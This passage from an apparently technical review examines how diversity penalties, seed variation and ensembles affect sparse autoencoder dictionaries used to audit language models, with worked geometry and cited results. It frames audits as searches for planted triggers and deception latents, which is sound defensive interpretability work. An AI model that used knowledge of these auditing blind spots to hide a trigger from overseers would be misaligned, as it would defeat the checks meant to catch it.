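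The example leaves out the sparsity penalty, all other latents and any variation in strength, and its weight of 0.005 is arbitrary. OrtSAE averages its penalty over all latents, so with 65,536 latents and an overall weight of 1, two latents that are each other's nearest neighbours would share a weight of only about 0.00003. With that weight, the same calculation gives a turn of about 6 degrees for a concept that occurs on one token in 10,000 and 23 degrees for one that occurs on one in 100,000. A realistic penalty might therefore distort the rare concepts that an audit is looking for while having little effect on common ones. These angles are calculated, and no published experiment appears to have measured the effect in a real SAE.

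*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a model's features can be similar. It describes small autoencoders trained to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. Each word is a known feature, so its direction in the network could be observed. Words that often appear together had similar directions, so "December" in a passage helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". No month was perpendicular to any other, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but did much better in real passages, where related words helped. A dictionary that separated the directions of these words would hide an overlap that the network relies on.

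This similarity was strongest when the autoencoder had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights, as language-model training usually does. With more dimensions, the months became nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had found the same pattern in simpler networks, where correlated features are perpendicular if there are enough dimensions and side by side otherwise. An auditor therefore can't assume either arrangement in a language model.

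Miller and colleagues give the best argument for separating the latents anyway. They start from the principle that changing one causal mechanism should not alter the others, and an auditor may accept slightly inaccurate directions in return for interventions with fewer side effects. But their evidence comes from a retrained language model, so it does not show that the separated directions describe the original model.

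*Toy Models of Superposition* also found that features which rarely occur together tend to point in opposite directions. The two features in the rotation example never occur together, so something else would have to explain why they are only 60 degrees apart, such as a more general concept that they share.

### "Bird" and "bird beyond animal"

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, estimated directions for more than 900 concepts in the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3. They took the concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. They require that moving along a concept's vector changes only that concept's probability. From this, they prove that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", but not to the vector for "mammal"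 itself.

Suppose "animal" is the vector (1, 0, 0), "bird" is (1, 1, 0) and "fish" is (1, 0, 1). "Bird" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "animal" and 0.5 with "fish". The effect of a diversity penalty on the "bird" latent depends on whether the dictionary also has a latent for "animal".

A diversity objective can turn the "bird" latent from (1, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0), which represents what birds have beyond other animals. The "animal" and "bird" latents then both fire on birds, and the reconstruction is still exact. This may be the better decomposition, because removing the new "bird" latent from a bird's activation leaves (1, 0, 0), an animal of no particular kind, whereas removing the old one leaves nothing. An auditor could use the new latent to test whether some behaviour depends on birds or on animals in general.

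The label can mislead an auditor, because both versions of the direction fire on the same texts and would probably both be called "birds". An auditor who adds the new direction to a text about rocks adds the bird part without the animal part, a combination the model may never have used. If this has little effect, the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model does not use the concept.

If the dictionary has no "animal" latent, the diversity penalty pushes "bird" and "fish" apart as in the rotation example, and both lose some of the animal component they share. The sparsity penalty favours a dictionary without an "animal" latent, because "animal" and "bird" are unstable together, like "dog" and "labrador" earlier. Dorrell also shows that mutually exclusive latents such as "bird" and "fish" are stable at any angle if at least half of all tokens activate none of them. A diversity penalty that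 aims for the cleaner decomposition therefore has to outweigh the sparsity penalty.

The evidence that language models use this geometry is mixed. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) repeated the test on Gemma 2B and found that the difference between a specific concept and its parent was nearly perpendicular to the parent. The same pattern appeared in a model built only from how often words occur near one another, so it does not show that Gemma has a special mechanism for hierarchies. In the paper's fitted model, the vectors for a word and its parent have a cosine of about 0.29, so the overlap between individual words may be much smaller than in the bird example.

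*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* objects that the perpendicular pattern appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Nava and Wyart's control partly answers this objection, because the result moved well away from perpendicular when they assigned parents at random. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues studied only the vectors the model uses to choose its output words, and only concepts that fit in one token. Auditors, however, usually train SAEs on earlier layers.

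*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) shows that a training method can distort similar features. Its synthetic data has 11 known parent concepts, three of which have three children each, for 20 concepts in total. Standard and BatchTopK SAEs preserved the similarity between siblings but absorbed parents into children. Matryoshka SAEs kept the levels apart but gave siblings negative cosines that the true features did not have. The experiment did not test a similarity penalty, but it shows that fixing absorption can introduce a different error.

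The study introduces a Matching Pursuit SAE, which is designed for features that are perpendicular between levels but can overlap within a level. It recovered both kinds of structure until the siblings became very similar. This success is narrow because Matching Pursuit did badly on the much larger benchmark described earlier.

Sometimes no single latent can pick out a child concept, whatever the penalty. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out when a standard SAE can separate a concept from everything else. Suppose that on some axis birds are at 0 and other animals are at −1 and 1. A latent fires on one side of a boundary, so any latent that fires on the birds also fires on some other animals. Two latents with opposite encoder directions can isolate the birds, because only birds activate both. A rule that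 allows only one latent per concept would rule out this pair.

### Features that need neighbouring directions

An SAE needs several similar latents to describe a feature manifold, such as the circle of weekdays, point by point. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) uses this similarity to find manifolds. The method clusters the SAE's decoder directions, reconstructs activations from one cluster at a time and examines the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, it found circles for days, months and years. If a diversity penalty had already spread the directions apart, this search might find nothing.

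Seven evenly spaced days on a circle are about 51 degrees apart, so neighbouring latents have a cosine of 0.62. Seven perpendicular directions do not fit in a plane, so if training made the latents perpendicular, on average at most two-sevenths of each one's squared length could lie in the plane of the circle. A latent firing alone would then reconstruct at most 29 percent of its day's squared length, on average. The allocation model of Michaud and colleagues assumes that every latent for a manifold stays within the manifold's own subspace, but a strong diversity penalty would push latents out of it.

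The reconstruction term would penalize such a large loss. The SAE would more likely use fewer latents, for example one for each end of the circle's two axes. Those four latents could reconstruct every day, with at most two active at a time. But an auditor who searched for a "Tuesday" latent would not find one.

This smaller dictionary may be closer to what the model uses. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to judge which of two US cities lies further north or west, and it stored each city's two coordinates as directions. When they kept only the subspace that carries the coordinates and replaced the other dimensions, more than 90 percent of the total, with their averages, accuracy fell from 97.9 to 93.2 percent. When they removed the coordinates instead, it fell to 22.4 percent. An SAE might divide this map among many regional latents, but the network computes with two numbers, so fewer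 and more distinct directions would describe it more faithfully.

The shape of the weekday feature is also in dispute. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests whether activations that fall between two days reflect movement around the circle or a shift caused by the surrounding text. It takes web excerpts that end in a weekday and substitutes each of the seven days while keeping the earlier text unchanged. If the days are separate spokes, one latent per day is the right description. But neighbouring spokes in a plane would be about 51 degrees apart, so a penalty on similarity would still rotate their latents away from each other.

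### Variety from directions that the model ignores

A latent can be unlike all the others because it represents nothing, as with the frozen random decoders and ghosted prototypes described earlier. Requiring each latent to explain some variance does not solve this, because a model's activations can vary along directions that barely affect its behaviour.

These examples show that variety scores can reward useless directions, but not that a penalty creates such directions during training. In an SAE, the reconstruction term favors latents that stay near the data. OrtSAE's extra dead latents are a warning sign, but dead latents are easy to find and remove. Latents that fire on real variation without affecting the output are harder to detect, and only an intervention can identify them.

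### Overlap that moves into the encoder

Most diversity penalties act only on decoder directions. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, show that an SAE can compensate for overlap in the encoder while its decoder directions stay similar. They define the effective interference between latents *i* and *j* as

$$I_{ij}=(d_i^{\top}d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_iz_j]$$

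where *z* is a latent's strength. This equals the cosine multiplied by how often the two fire together and by the average product of their strengths when they do. Two latents with a cosine of 0.5 that fire together on 1 percent of tokens, with an average product of 4, have an effective interference of 0.02. Two copies that never fire together have none.

Suppose latents A and B have decoder directions with a cosine of 0.5, and an activation contains A at strength 2 and B at strength 1. An encoder that uses the decoder directions computes 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 for A and 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for B. The SAE can correct these values by subtracting a bias, multiplying each value by a gain, or giving each latent an encoder direction perpendicular to the other's decoder direction.

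| Encoder | A = 2, B = 1 | A = 2, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same directions as the decoder | 2.5 and 2 | 3 and 3 |
| With biases of −0.5 and −1 | 2 and 1 | 2.5 and 2 |
| With gains of 0.8 and 0.5 | 2 and 1 | 2.4 and 1.5 |
| Separate encoder directions | 2 and 1 | 2 and 2 |

The bias and gain are correct only for typical strengths of these two latents, while separate encoder directions work for any strengths. The decoder cosine is 0.5 in every row.

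Costa and Tolooshams tested this with four kinds of SAE on the small language model Pythia-160M. During training, the overall overlap between decoder directions rose while effective interference fell from its peak. When the encoder had no bias, no gain and no directions of its own, latents that often fired strongly together became nearly perpendicular. When the encoder had any of these three, more of these pairs kept a positive cosine, and the learned biases and gains were close to the predicted values. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had reported a related pattern, that a latent's encoder and decoder directions differed more when it had close neighbours.

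A high decoder cosine is therefore weak evidence that two latents interfere. Conversely, if a penalty forces two decoder directions apart, the encoder could still fire both latents on the same tokens. Decoder scores would improve, but the auditor would still see two entries for one concept. Costa and Tolooshams did not train with a diversity penalty, so this is an inference from their mechanism. OrtSAE's lower absorption suggests that a penalty has at least some effect on when latents fire, because absorption depends on this.

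### Possible remedies

A penalty that applied only to cosines above 0.8 would leave moderately similar features unpenalized. The two latents in the rotation example would not turn, and neither would those for neighbouring weekdays. But the threshold would also leave absorption unpenalized. In the earlier example, the "short" latent that had absorbed "starts with S" had a cosine of 0.71 with the general latent, the same as the cosine between "bird" and "animal" here. No threshold on decoder directions can distinguish these cases, because the difference is whether the general latent also fires.

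Levinson argues that penalising latents that others can rebuild is more sensitive to meaning than treating all pairs the same way, as OrtSAE does. But "bird" can easily be rebuilt from "animal" and the part specific to birds, so this method also penalises a "bird" latent.

Weighting the penalty could protect rare concepts. If the penalty on a pair were 0.05 times the frequency of its rarer latent, the rare latent in the rotation example would turn by 1.2 degrees instead of 9.3. C2R's weighting by activity does not give this protection, because it adds the activity of the two latents. In a batch of 10,000 tokens, the common latent would contribute about 32 to that sum and the rare one 10, so the common latent would account for most of the penalty on its rare neighbour. Weighting by explanation quality would discourage noise, but it could also discard a real concept that is hard to describe.

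Another option is to weight each cosine by how often the two latents fire together, as effective interference does. "Bird" and "fish" would then incur no penalty if they never fired on the same token. *From Flat to Hierarchical* provides some support for this. Its Matching Pursuit dictionaries had more overlap overall than standard ones, but less among the latents that fired together. However, copies that fire on different tokens would also go unpenalized. Costa and Tolooshams also caution that their measure does not capture causal relevance.

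A kernel based on causal effects would address that gap by comparing latents' effects on the model's output. Suppose the output has two parts. The first equals the activation's first coordinate, and the second equals five times the activation's second coordinate. The third coordinate has no effect.

| Pair of latents | Cosine of directions | Cosine of effects |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) and (0.95, 0.31, 0) | 0.95 | 0.52 |
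| (0.71, 0, 0.71) and (0.71, 0, −0.71) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 0 | undefined, as the second has no effect |

A determinant computed from the directions scores the first pair as nearly redundant and the other two as ideal. A determinant computed from the effects is 2.4 for the first pair and zero for the others. Selecting pairs by this second determinant would keep the two latents with different effects and reject both the hidden duplicate and the unused direction.

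The nearest existing tool for comparing latents by their causal effects is the causal inner product that Park and colleagues use. A concept has one direction among the model's final activations and another among its output word vectors, and this inner product rescales the space so that the two directions match. It does not cover earlier layers, where a latent's effect depends on the text, so researchers would have to measure that effect by intervening. Testing 65,536 latents on 1,000 prompts would take more than 65 million interventions. A latent for a planted trigger might also have no measurable effect on ordinary text, so using a causal kernel built from ordinary prompts could discard the latent that matters most to the audit.

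## Do several dictionaries together cover more than one?

An auditor can train several dictionaries and use them all instead of making one dictionary more varied. Researchers have long combined the outputs of several predictive models, and such a group, called an ensemble, often makes smaller errors than its members do. Ensemble theory explains exactly how diversity among the members helps reduce error when their predictions are averaged. An auditor, however, needs at least one of the dictionaries to contain the right concept.

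### What diversity does for an average

Suppose *m* models predict the values *qᵢ*, their average is *q̄*, and the correct answer is *y*. The squared error of each model splits into three terms:

$$(q_i-y)^2=(q_i-\bar q)^2+2(q_i-\bar q)(\bar q-y)+(\bar q-y)^2$$

Now average this over the models. The differences *qᵢ* − *q̄* add up to zero, so the middle term vanishes. Rearranging the rest gives

$$(\bar q-y)^2=\frac1m\sum_i(q_i-y)^2-\frac1m\sum_i(q_i-\bar q)^2$$

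Krogh and Vedelsby showed in 1994 that the squared error of an ensemble's average prediction equals the mean squared error of its models minus the spread of their predictions, a result called the ambiguity decomposition. The spread is the mean squared distance of the predictions from their average. If two models predict 4 and 8 and the answer is 5, their squared errors are 1 and 9, with a mean of 5. Their average prediction is 6, and each lies 2 away from it, so the spread is 4. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 5 − 4 = 1.

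Extra spread reduces the ensemble's error only if the individual errors don't grow by the same amount. For example, predictions of 2 and 10 also average 6. Their spread is 16 and their mean error is 17, so the ensemble's error is still 1.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extend this result to the error expected over many random training runs:

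$$\text{expected error}=\text{noise}+\text{average bias}+\text{average variance}-\text{diversity}$$

Noise is the part of the answer that no model could predict. Bias is how far a model's typical prediction is from the best possible one, variance is how much its prediction changes between training runs, and diversity is the expected spread of predictions within the ensemble. The formula holds for squared error and several other losses, provided the rule for combining predictions suits the loss.

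Adding members of the same kind to an ensemble leaves their average bias and variance unchanged, so when Wood and colleagues enlarged an ensemble of decision trees that predicted house prices, all of the improvement came from diversity. Changing the kind of member alters bias, variance and diversity together. On handwritten digits, an ensemble of networks with 20 hidden units was more diverse than one of networks with 100, but it made larger errors because its members were much weaker. Wood and colleagues conclude that researchers should balance diversity against bias and variance rather than maximise it.

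Diversity among classifiers can make their majority vote less accurate. Suppose three classifiers answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right on a different third of them. Two of the three are wrong on every question, so the vote is always wrong. But an auditor with three dictionaries that each contained a different third of the relevant concepts would have all of them.

Wood and colleagues also prove that when answers count only as right or wrong, an ensemble's benefit over its average member always depends on the correct answers, so no measure of disagreement among the members can determine it alone. Measuring coverage has the same difficulty, because the differences between two dictionaries don't show whether either contains the concepts that matter.

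### When a second dictionary adds coverage

Suppose that a training run with a random seed has probability *p_c* of producing an adequate latent for concept *c*. If the runs are independent, all *m* of them miss the concept with probability (1 − *p_c*)^*m*. The expected coverage of the pooled dictionaries is therefore

$$1-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}(1-p_c)^m$$

If a dictionary has a 0.5 probability of covering each concept, one dictionary covers half of the concepts on average, and three together miss only 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. If half of the concepts have a probability of 1 and the other half have a probability of 0, one dictionary again covers half, but any number of dictionaries together still miss the other half.

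The expected gain from a second dictionary is the average of *p_c*(1 − *p_c*), which is 25 percentage points in the first case and none in the second. Only concepts that some runs find and others miss contribute to this gain. Averaging the dictionaries' reconstructions can still lower the error in the second case, because the dictionaries may make different small errors on the concepts they share.

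Some concepts probably have a near-zero probability of being recovered. In the synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, nearly all the features that SAEs recovered were among the most common, so another seed would probably have missed most of the same rare ones. Changing the recipe might help recover such concepts more than changing the seed. In the stitching experiments, for example, changing the dictionary's width revealed many new latents.

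### How much dictionaries differ between seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7.

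Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the small language model Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30 percent. Wider SAEs and those with more active latents overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which may explain why earlier studies had reported over 90 percent overlap on GPT-2.

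Paulo and Belrose then compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds. About 35 percent of latents had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. If every latent had the same independent 42 percent chance of a match in each other SAE, that share would be only 0.58⁸, or 1.3 percent. Some latents are therefore much easier to reproduce than others. Together, the nine SAEs contain roughly 100,000 latents that appear in only one of them.

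These unshared latents were often easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted its firing well (a score of 0.865, where 1 is perfect). The latent matched to it in another SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and fired on something unrelated. On average, though, latents found in more of the SAEs had better explanations.

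The pool may contain fewer than 100,000 extra concepts. If one SAE divides French words by topic and another divides them by grammar, their latents won't match, even though both dictionaries represent French. A low match rate measures how differently two dictionaries divide up the activations, so it gives at most an upper limit on how many concepts one has and the other lacks.

### Stable and unstable latents

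In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. To estimate how reproducible each latent in one SAE is, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

Most latents reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or almost none. About 52 percent were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5 percent. The remaining 38 percent or so fell in between. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which had levelled off at about 8 percent after ten billion tokens.

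Extra seeds are a poor way to find any particular unstable latent. A latent with a 2 percent chance of appearing in each run has only a 15 percent chance of appearing at least once in eight runs. Even 96 runs would miss it about one time in seven. Each new run adds many unstable latents, but mostly different ones.

Unstable latents fired on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. They also tended to represent spelling and formatting patterns. The word "substring" occurred in 39 percent of their explanations but in only 11 percent of those for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also tested the effect of removing latents from the reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because the unstable ones fired less often. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's prediction of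 the next token.

The low average effect of the unstable latents does not prove that an auditor can ignore them, because a latent for a rare trigger would also have almost no average effect on ordinary text. A few of the unstable latents might represent rare behaviour that an auditor would want to know about.

Gerasimov and colleagues also offer an explanation for the instability. They found that the unstable latents of one SAE lie mostly in the same subspace as those of another, even though the individual directions differ. A subspace is a flat region through the origin, such as a line or a plane. If several features lie in one plane, many different sets of latents can describe that plane about equally well, and the seed may determine which set the SAE learns.

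They tested this idea on artificial activations in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and another 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the first group almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the second group reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly, although the SAEs found the plane. In this case, pooling dictionaries mainly adds new descriptions of the same plane.

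The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. The unstable latents there have an effective rank of 59 to 65 percent of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for stable ones. A shared region of that size, 450 to 500 dimensions, has room for many distinct concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

### Eight SAEs against one larger SAE

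A pool of eight dictionaries has eight times as many latents as one dictionary, so the fair comparison is with a single SAE of the same total size. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) made this comparison for two kinds of ensemble, with the larger SAE trained to have a similar number of active latents.

Naive bagging averaged the reconstructions of eight SAEs trained with different seeds. Each reconstruction is a weighted sum of decoder directions, so averaging them is equivalent to joining the eight dictionaries into one and dividing every latent's strength by eight, without merging or removing any latents.

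Boosting trains the SAEs in sequence, each on whatever its predecessors left unexplained. This is meant to keep later SAEs from relearning the same directions. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the first SAE reconstructs (2, 0). The second SAE trains on the remainder, (0, 1), so learning the first direction again would not reduce its error. But an L1 penalty makes latents fire slightly too weakly, so the first SAE might return (1.95, 0) instead. The remainder would then be (0.05, 1), and a later SAE could use a latent to capture the 0.05 left in the first direction.

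| Measure | One larger SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, Gemma 2 2B | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Explained variance, Pythia-160M | 0.987 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| Stability, Gemma 2 2B | 0.268 | 0.633 | 0.583 |
| Concept detection, Pythia-70M | 74.3% | 75.8% | 74.6% |
| Bias removal, professor and nurse, Pythia-70M | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.066 |

Boosting reconstructed activations best on all three models tested. Its training directly targets reconstruction, since each new SAE is trained on the error left by the earlier ones. Naive bagging beat the larger SAE on Gemma but not on Pythia-160M or GELU-1L, a one-layer language model.

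Both ensembles scored much higher on stability, the average cosine between a latent and its closest match in any of four repeat runs. But the comparison favours ensembles, because each repeat of an ensemble contains eight separately trained SAEs. A latent in an ensemble is therefore compared with latents from 32 training runs, while a latent in the larger SAE is compared with latents from only four. Part of the ensembles' advantage would appear even if every SAE were equally reproducible.

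Concept detection is the closest of these measures to audit coverage. For each of four tasks, Gadgil and colleagues selected the latent that best separated texts with and without a concept, then tested a classifier that used only that latent. The tasks were to identify the sentiment of a review, the programming language of a piece of code, the topic of a news article and the language of a parliamentary document. The percentages in the table are averages over the four tasks. Naive bagging did slightly better than the larger SAE, but their 95 percent intervals overlap on every task.

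With the best two latents for each concept, boosting overtook naive bagging, averaging 78.7 percent against 77.0. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the later SAEs in a boosted ensemble learn narrower concepts, which have to be combined to detect a broad one. On Pythia-160M, the first SAE had a latent for general programming terms, while the last had one for specific terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". This could suit an auditor looking for details, but one searching for a broad concept might find only parts of it.

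All four tasks concerned common concepts, which a single dictionary probably represents already, so a second one could add little. Gadgil and colleagues did not count the concepts that only the ensemble found.

### Why duplicates get in the way of ablation

The last row of the table gives scores on the spurious correlation removal test described earlier. The classifier had to distinguish professors from nurses after training on biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. Gadgil and colleagues removed the 20 latents most closely related to gender. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the classifier did as well as one trained on balanced data.

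Naive bagging scored 0.021, less than half the larger SAE's 0.047, while boosting scored 0.066. The ranking was the same for the other three pairs of professions. Gadgil and colleagues attribute bagging's poor result to duplicates, because an ensemble can contain more than 20 similar latents for gender.

Suppose each SAE represents gender with five latents, such as one for "she" and one for "his". Removing 20 latents from one SAE is enough to remove all five. A bagged ensemble has eight copies of each latent, 40 in all, and each copy contributes an eighth of the original strength. Removing 20 of them removes only half of the gender information, and the classifier can still use the rest.

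Ablating one latent for deception might have little effect because seven copies of it still contribute the same direction. An auditor could then make the serious mistake of concluding that the model's behaviour does not depend on that direction. Grouping similar latents and ablating each group together would avoid this. If all eight copies of each latent fired together, the 50 places in an *AuditBench* list would also cover only about six concepts.

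These scores are weak evidence. Even the best method removed less than 7 percent of the bias, and the intervals for boosting and the larger SAE overlap. Chanin also tested this benchmark and found it too unreliable for comparing SAEs. The large gap between bagging and boosting has a clear mechanism, so it is more credible than the small gap between boosting and the larger SAE.

### Pools without duplicates

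Removing duplicate latents from a pool of several dictionaries keeps whatever the extra dictionaries add. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs and discarded any that had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one already in the pool. They then estimated how often each remaining latent reappears across seeds and used the 16,384 most reproducible ones to initialize a new SAE.

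After brief training, this SAE explained nearly as much variance as a standard one and scored similarly on SAEBench. A similar SAE built from the least reproducible latents did much worse. Researchers can get a reproducible dictionary with little loss in reconstruction if they have the compute to train several SAEs first.

A selection like this improves reproducibility but reduces breadth, because the new SAE is no larger than any of the originals and the procedure is designed to drop latents found in only one run. An auditor who wants coverage would keep the whole pool, but reading it would be tedious. Based on the shares given earlier, each SAE has about 8,600 stable latents and 1,600 unstable ones. A pool of eight SAEs would contain the same 8,600 stable latents and as many as 12,800 different unstable ones, many of them for fragments of words.

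The threshold can also remove distinct concepts. A pool that allowed no cosine above 0.7 would keep only one of "animal" and "bird", whose cosine was 0.71 in the earlier example.

### Training dictionaries to agree

Other researchers treat differences between seeds as a fault to correct. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a latent is more likely to correspond to a real feature if several SAEs learn it. They trained two SAEs on artificial data with 512 known features in 256 dimensions. A latent's similarity to its counterpart in the other SAE correlated at 0.625 with its similarity to a true feature.

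In many runs, however, about 15 latents in each SAE closely matched latents in the other SAE but did not match any true feature. These latents rarely fired. Marks and colleagues avoided them by restarting any SAE that had too many inactive latents early in training.

Their full method, mutual feature regularisation, also adds a penalty when SAEs trained side by side disagree:

$$\alpha\,\big(1-\text{average best cosine between the two dictionaries}\big)$$

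With more than two SAEs, it averages this over all pairs. The method recovered more of the true features on the artificial data. On GPT-2, the penalty lowered the reconstruction error from 0.00160 to 0.00132 with six active latents per token, but raised it from 0.00105 to 0.00114 with 30. These GPT-2 SAEs were very weak. They had trained on only two million tokens, and inserting their reconstructions raised GPT-2's prediction loss from 3.12 to between 9 and 11.

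A penalty of this kind also makes agreement between SAEs weaker evidence that a latent is a real feature. A real feature is a good explanation when two independent runs produce the same latent, but SAEs trained with the penalty may match only because training rewarded them for it.

Agreement can also rise because a dictionary has shrunk. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a penalty on the squared size of an SAE's weights. The share of live latents that matched across seeds rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But in the paper's main test on Pythia-70M, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents stayed alive.

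In absolute numbers, the shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600, while the dictionary lost more than 14,000 other latents. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from this smaller effective size, but they did not compare the result with an ordinary SAE of about 1,700 latents. The starting figure is also oddly low, since Paulo and Belrose found 42 percent agreement on a related model with nearly the same criterion.

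The surviving latents were somewhat more useful for steering, with a success rate of 13.0 percent against 6.3 percent, but these rates count only latents with a valid explanation. All 300 latents sampled from the ordinary SAE had one, compared with 185 of 300 from the penalised SAE. An auditor using the penalised SAE would get a shorter list of latents, with a larger share reproducible, but over a third would have no valid explanation.

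### Same directions, different descriptions

Two SAEs with identical dictionaries can still decompose the same activation differently. Suppose both have latents for "red" along (1, 0), "square" along (0, 1) and "red square" along (0.71, 0.71). One SAE might reconstruct the activation (1, 1) with the first two latents and the other with the third alone. Both reconstructions are exact, but an auditor would read "red" and "square" from one and "red square" from the other.

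*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that this can happen even when every latent is in use. It also seems to be common in practice. The matched decoder directions of two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had an average cosine of 0.81, but only 40 percent of the latents that fired in either SAE on a given input fired in both.

Letting latents take negative values, so that one latent can represent both ends of an axis, raised this overlap to 63 percent. Nelson and colleagues then added a penalty on the squared cosines between latents likely to fire together, which is an orthogonality penalty restricted to small groups. This penalty raised the overlap in firing from 52 to 59 percent on the image model DINOv2 but lowered it from 63 to 53 percent on Pythia-160M.

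The dictionaries became more or less consistent, but none of these changes noticeably improved detection of the labelled concepts. On Pythia-160M, all versions had an accuracy between 0.906 and 0.909.

*Beyond SAEs* attributes much of the inconsistency to the encoder, which selects the active latents in a single step. Its method instead selects them by running a separate optimisation for each input. It also penalises similar latents, but only when they fire on the same input. Across four language and image models, the average cosine similarity between matched latents was 0.84, about 18 percent above the average for six kinds of SAE. Concept detection again stayed close to that of the best existing SAEs.

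Some of the additional reproducible latents split a familiar concept into finer ones. On the image model CLIP, an ordinary SAE had one latent for beer bottles in general. The new dictionary had five latents with similar directions, including ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. These distinctions may be useful, but counting reproducible latents would give five concepts where the ordinary SAE had one.

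### When agreement is evidence

Agreement seems to track real structure. In the 16 artificial settings of *Beyond SAEs*, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. Each data point is a whole method in one setting, so part of the correlation may arise because some settings are easier for every method. The result supports using agreement to check a whole dictionary more than to test an individual latent.

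As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Automatic explanations of the latents still scored well, but few latents reappeared across seeds, so the failure was visible in the reproducibility results and not in the explanation scores.

However, duplicates can inflate agreement. Suppose two dictionaries of ten latents each contain six copies of a "French" latent and four latents that match nothing in the other dictionary. Six of the ten latents match, so agreement is 60 percent. If each dictionary kept only one "French" latent, one of five would match, and agreement would be 20 percent.

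*Beyond SAEs* found this effect in a dictionary of 12,288 latents on CLIP. Without the penalty on similar latents, 5,564 were duplicates and the average cosine similarity between seeds was 0.85. With the penalty, there was one duplicate and the average was 0.78. The more repetitive dictionary scored better, but its score fell once the researchers removed its duplicates. Researchers should therefore remove duplicates before comparing seeds.

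A match in direction also doesn't guarantee a match in function. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ablated a latent in one SAE and, separately, its match in an SAE with another seed, then compared the resulting changes in an image model's output. Li counted a pair as equivalent if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

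In three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, 12, 41 and 70 percent of pairs were equivalent. In the first combination, 208 of 512 pairs failed the equivalence test even though both their encoder and decoder cosines were above 0.7. No pair passed when Li matched latents to those of an SAE with random decoder directions, so passes are unlikely to be due to chance.

Li also tried to reproduce each ablation with a weighted combination of all the latents in the second SAE. This rarely helped when the original match was poor. Even if two dictionaries describe the same subspace, as Gerasimov and colleagues propose, an auditor may not be able to rebuild one dictionary's latents from the other's. A second dictionary can therefore offer new interventions without containing any new concepts.

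Auditors lose coverage when they keep only the latents that several dictionaries agree on. Suppose a rare concept has a 20 percent chance of appearing in each dictionary. The probability that at least one of eight independent dictionaries contains it is 83 percent, but the probability that at least four do is only 6 percent. A rule that keeps only latents found in at least half of the runs would therefore almost always discard it. An auditor can avoid this loss by keeping every latent, recording how many runs produced it, and using interventions to test the rare ones that look relevant.

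## Do less redundant dictionaries lead to better audits?

A dictionary helps an audit only if it contains an adequate latent for the concept, that latent appears among the entries the auditor reads, and the auditor draws the right conclusion from it. Suppose the probabilities of these steps are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The dictionary then leads to a correct finding 9 percent of the time. If removing duplicates raised the first probability to 0.8, that figure would rise to 12 percent. Doubling the last probability instead would raise it to 18 percent.

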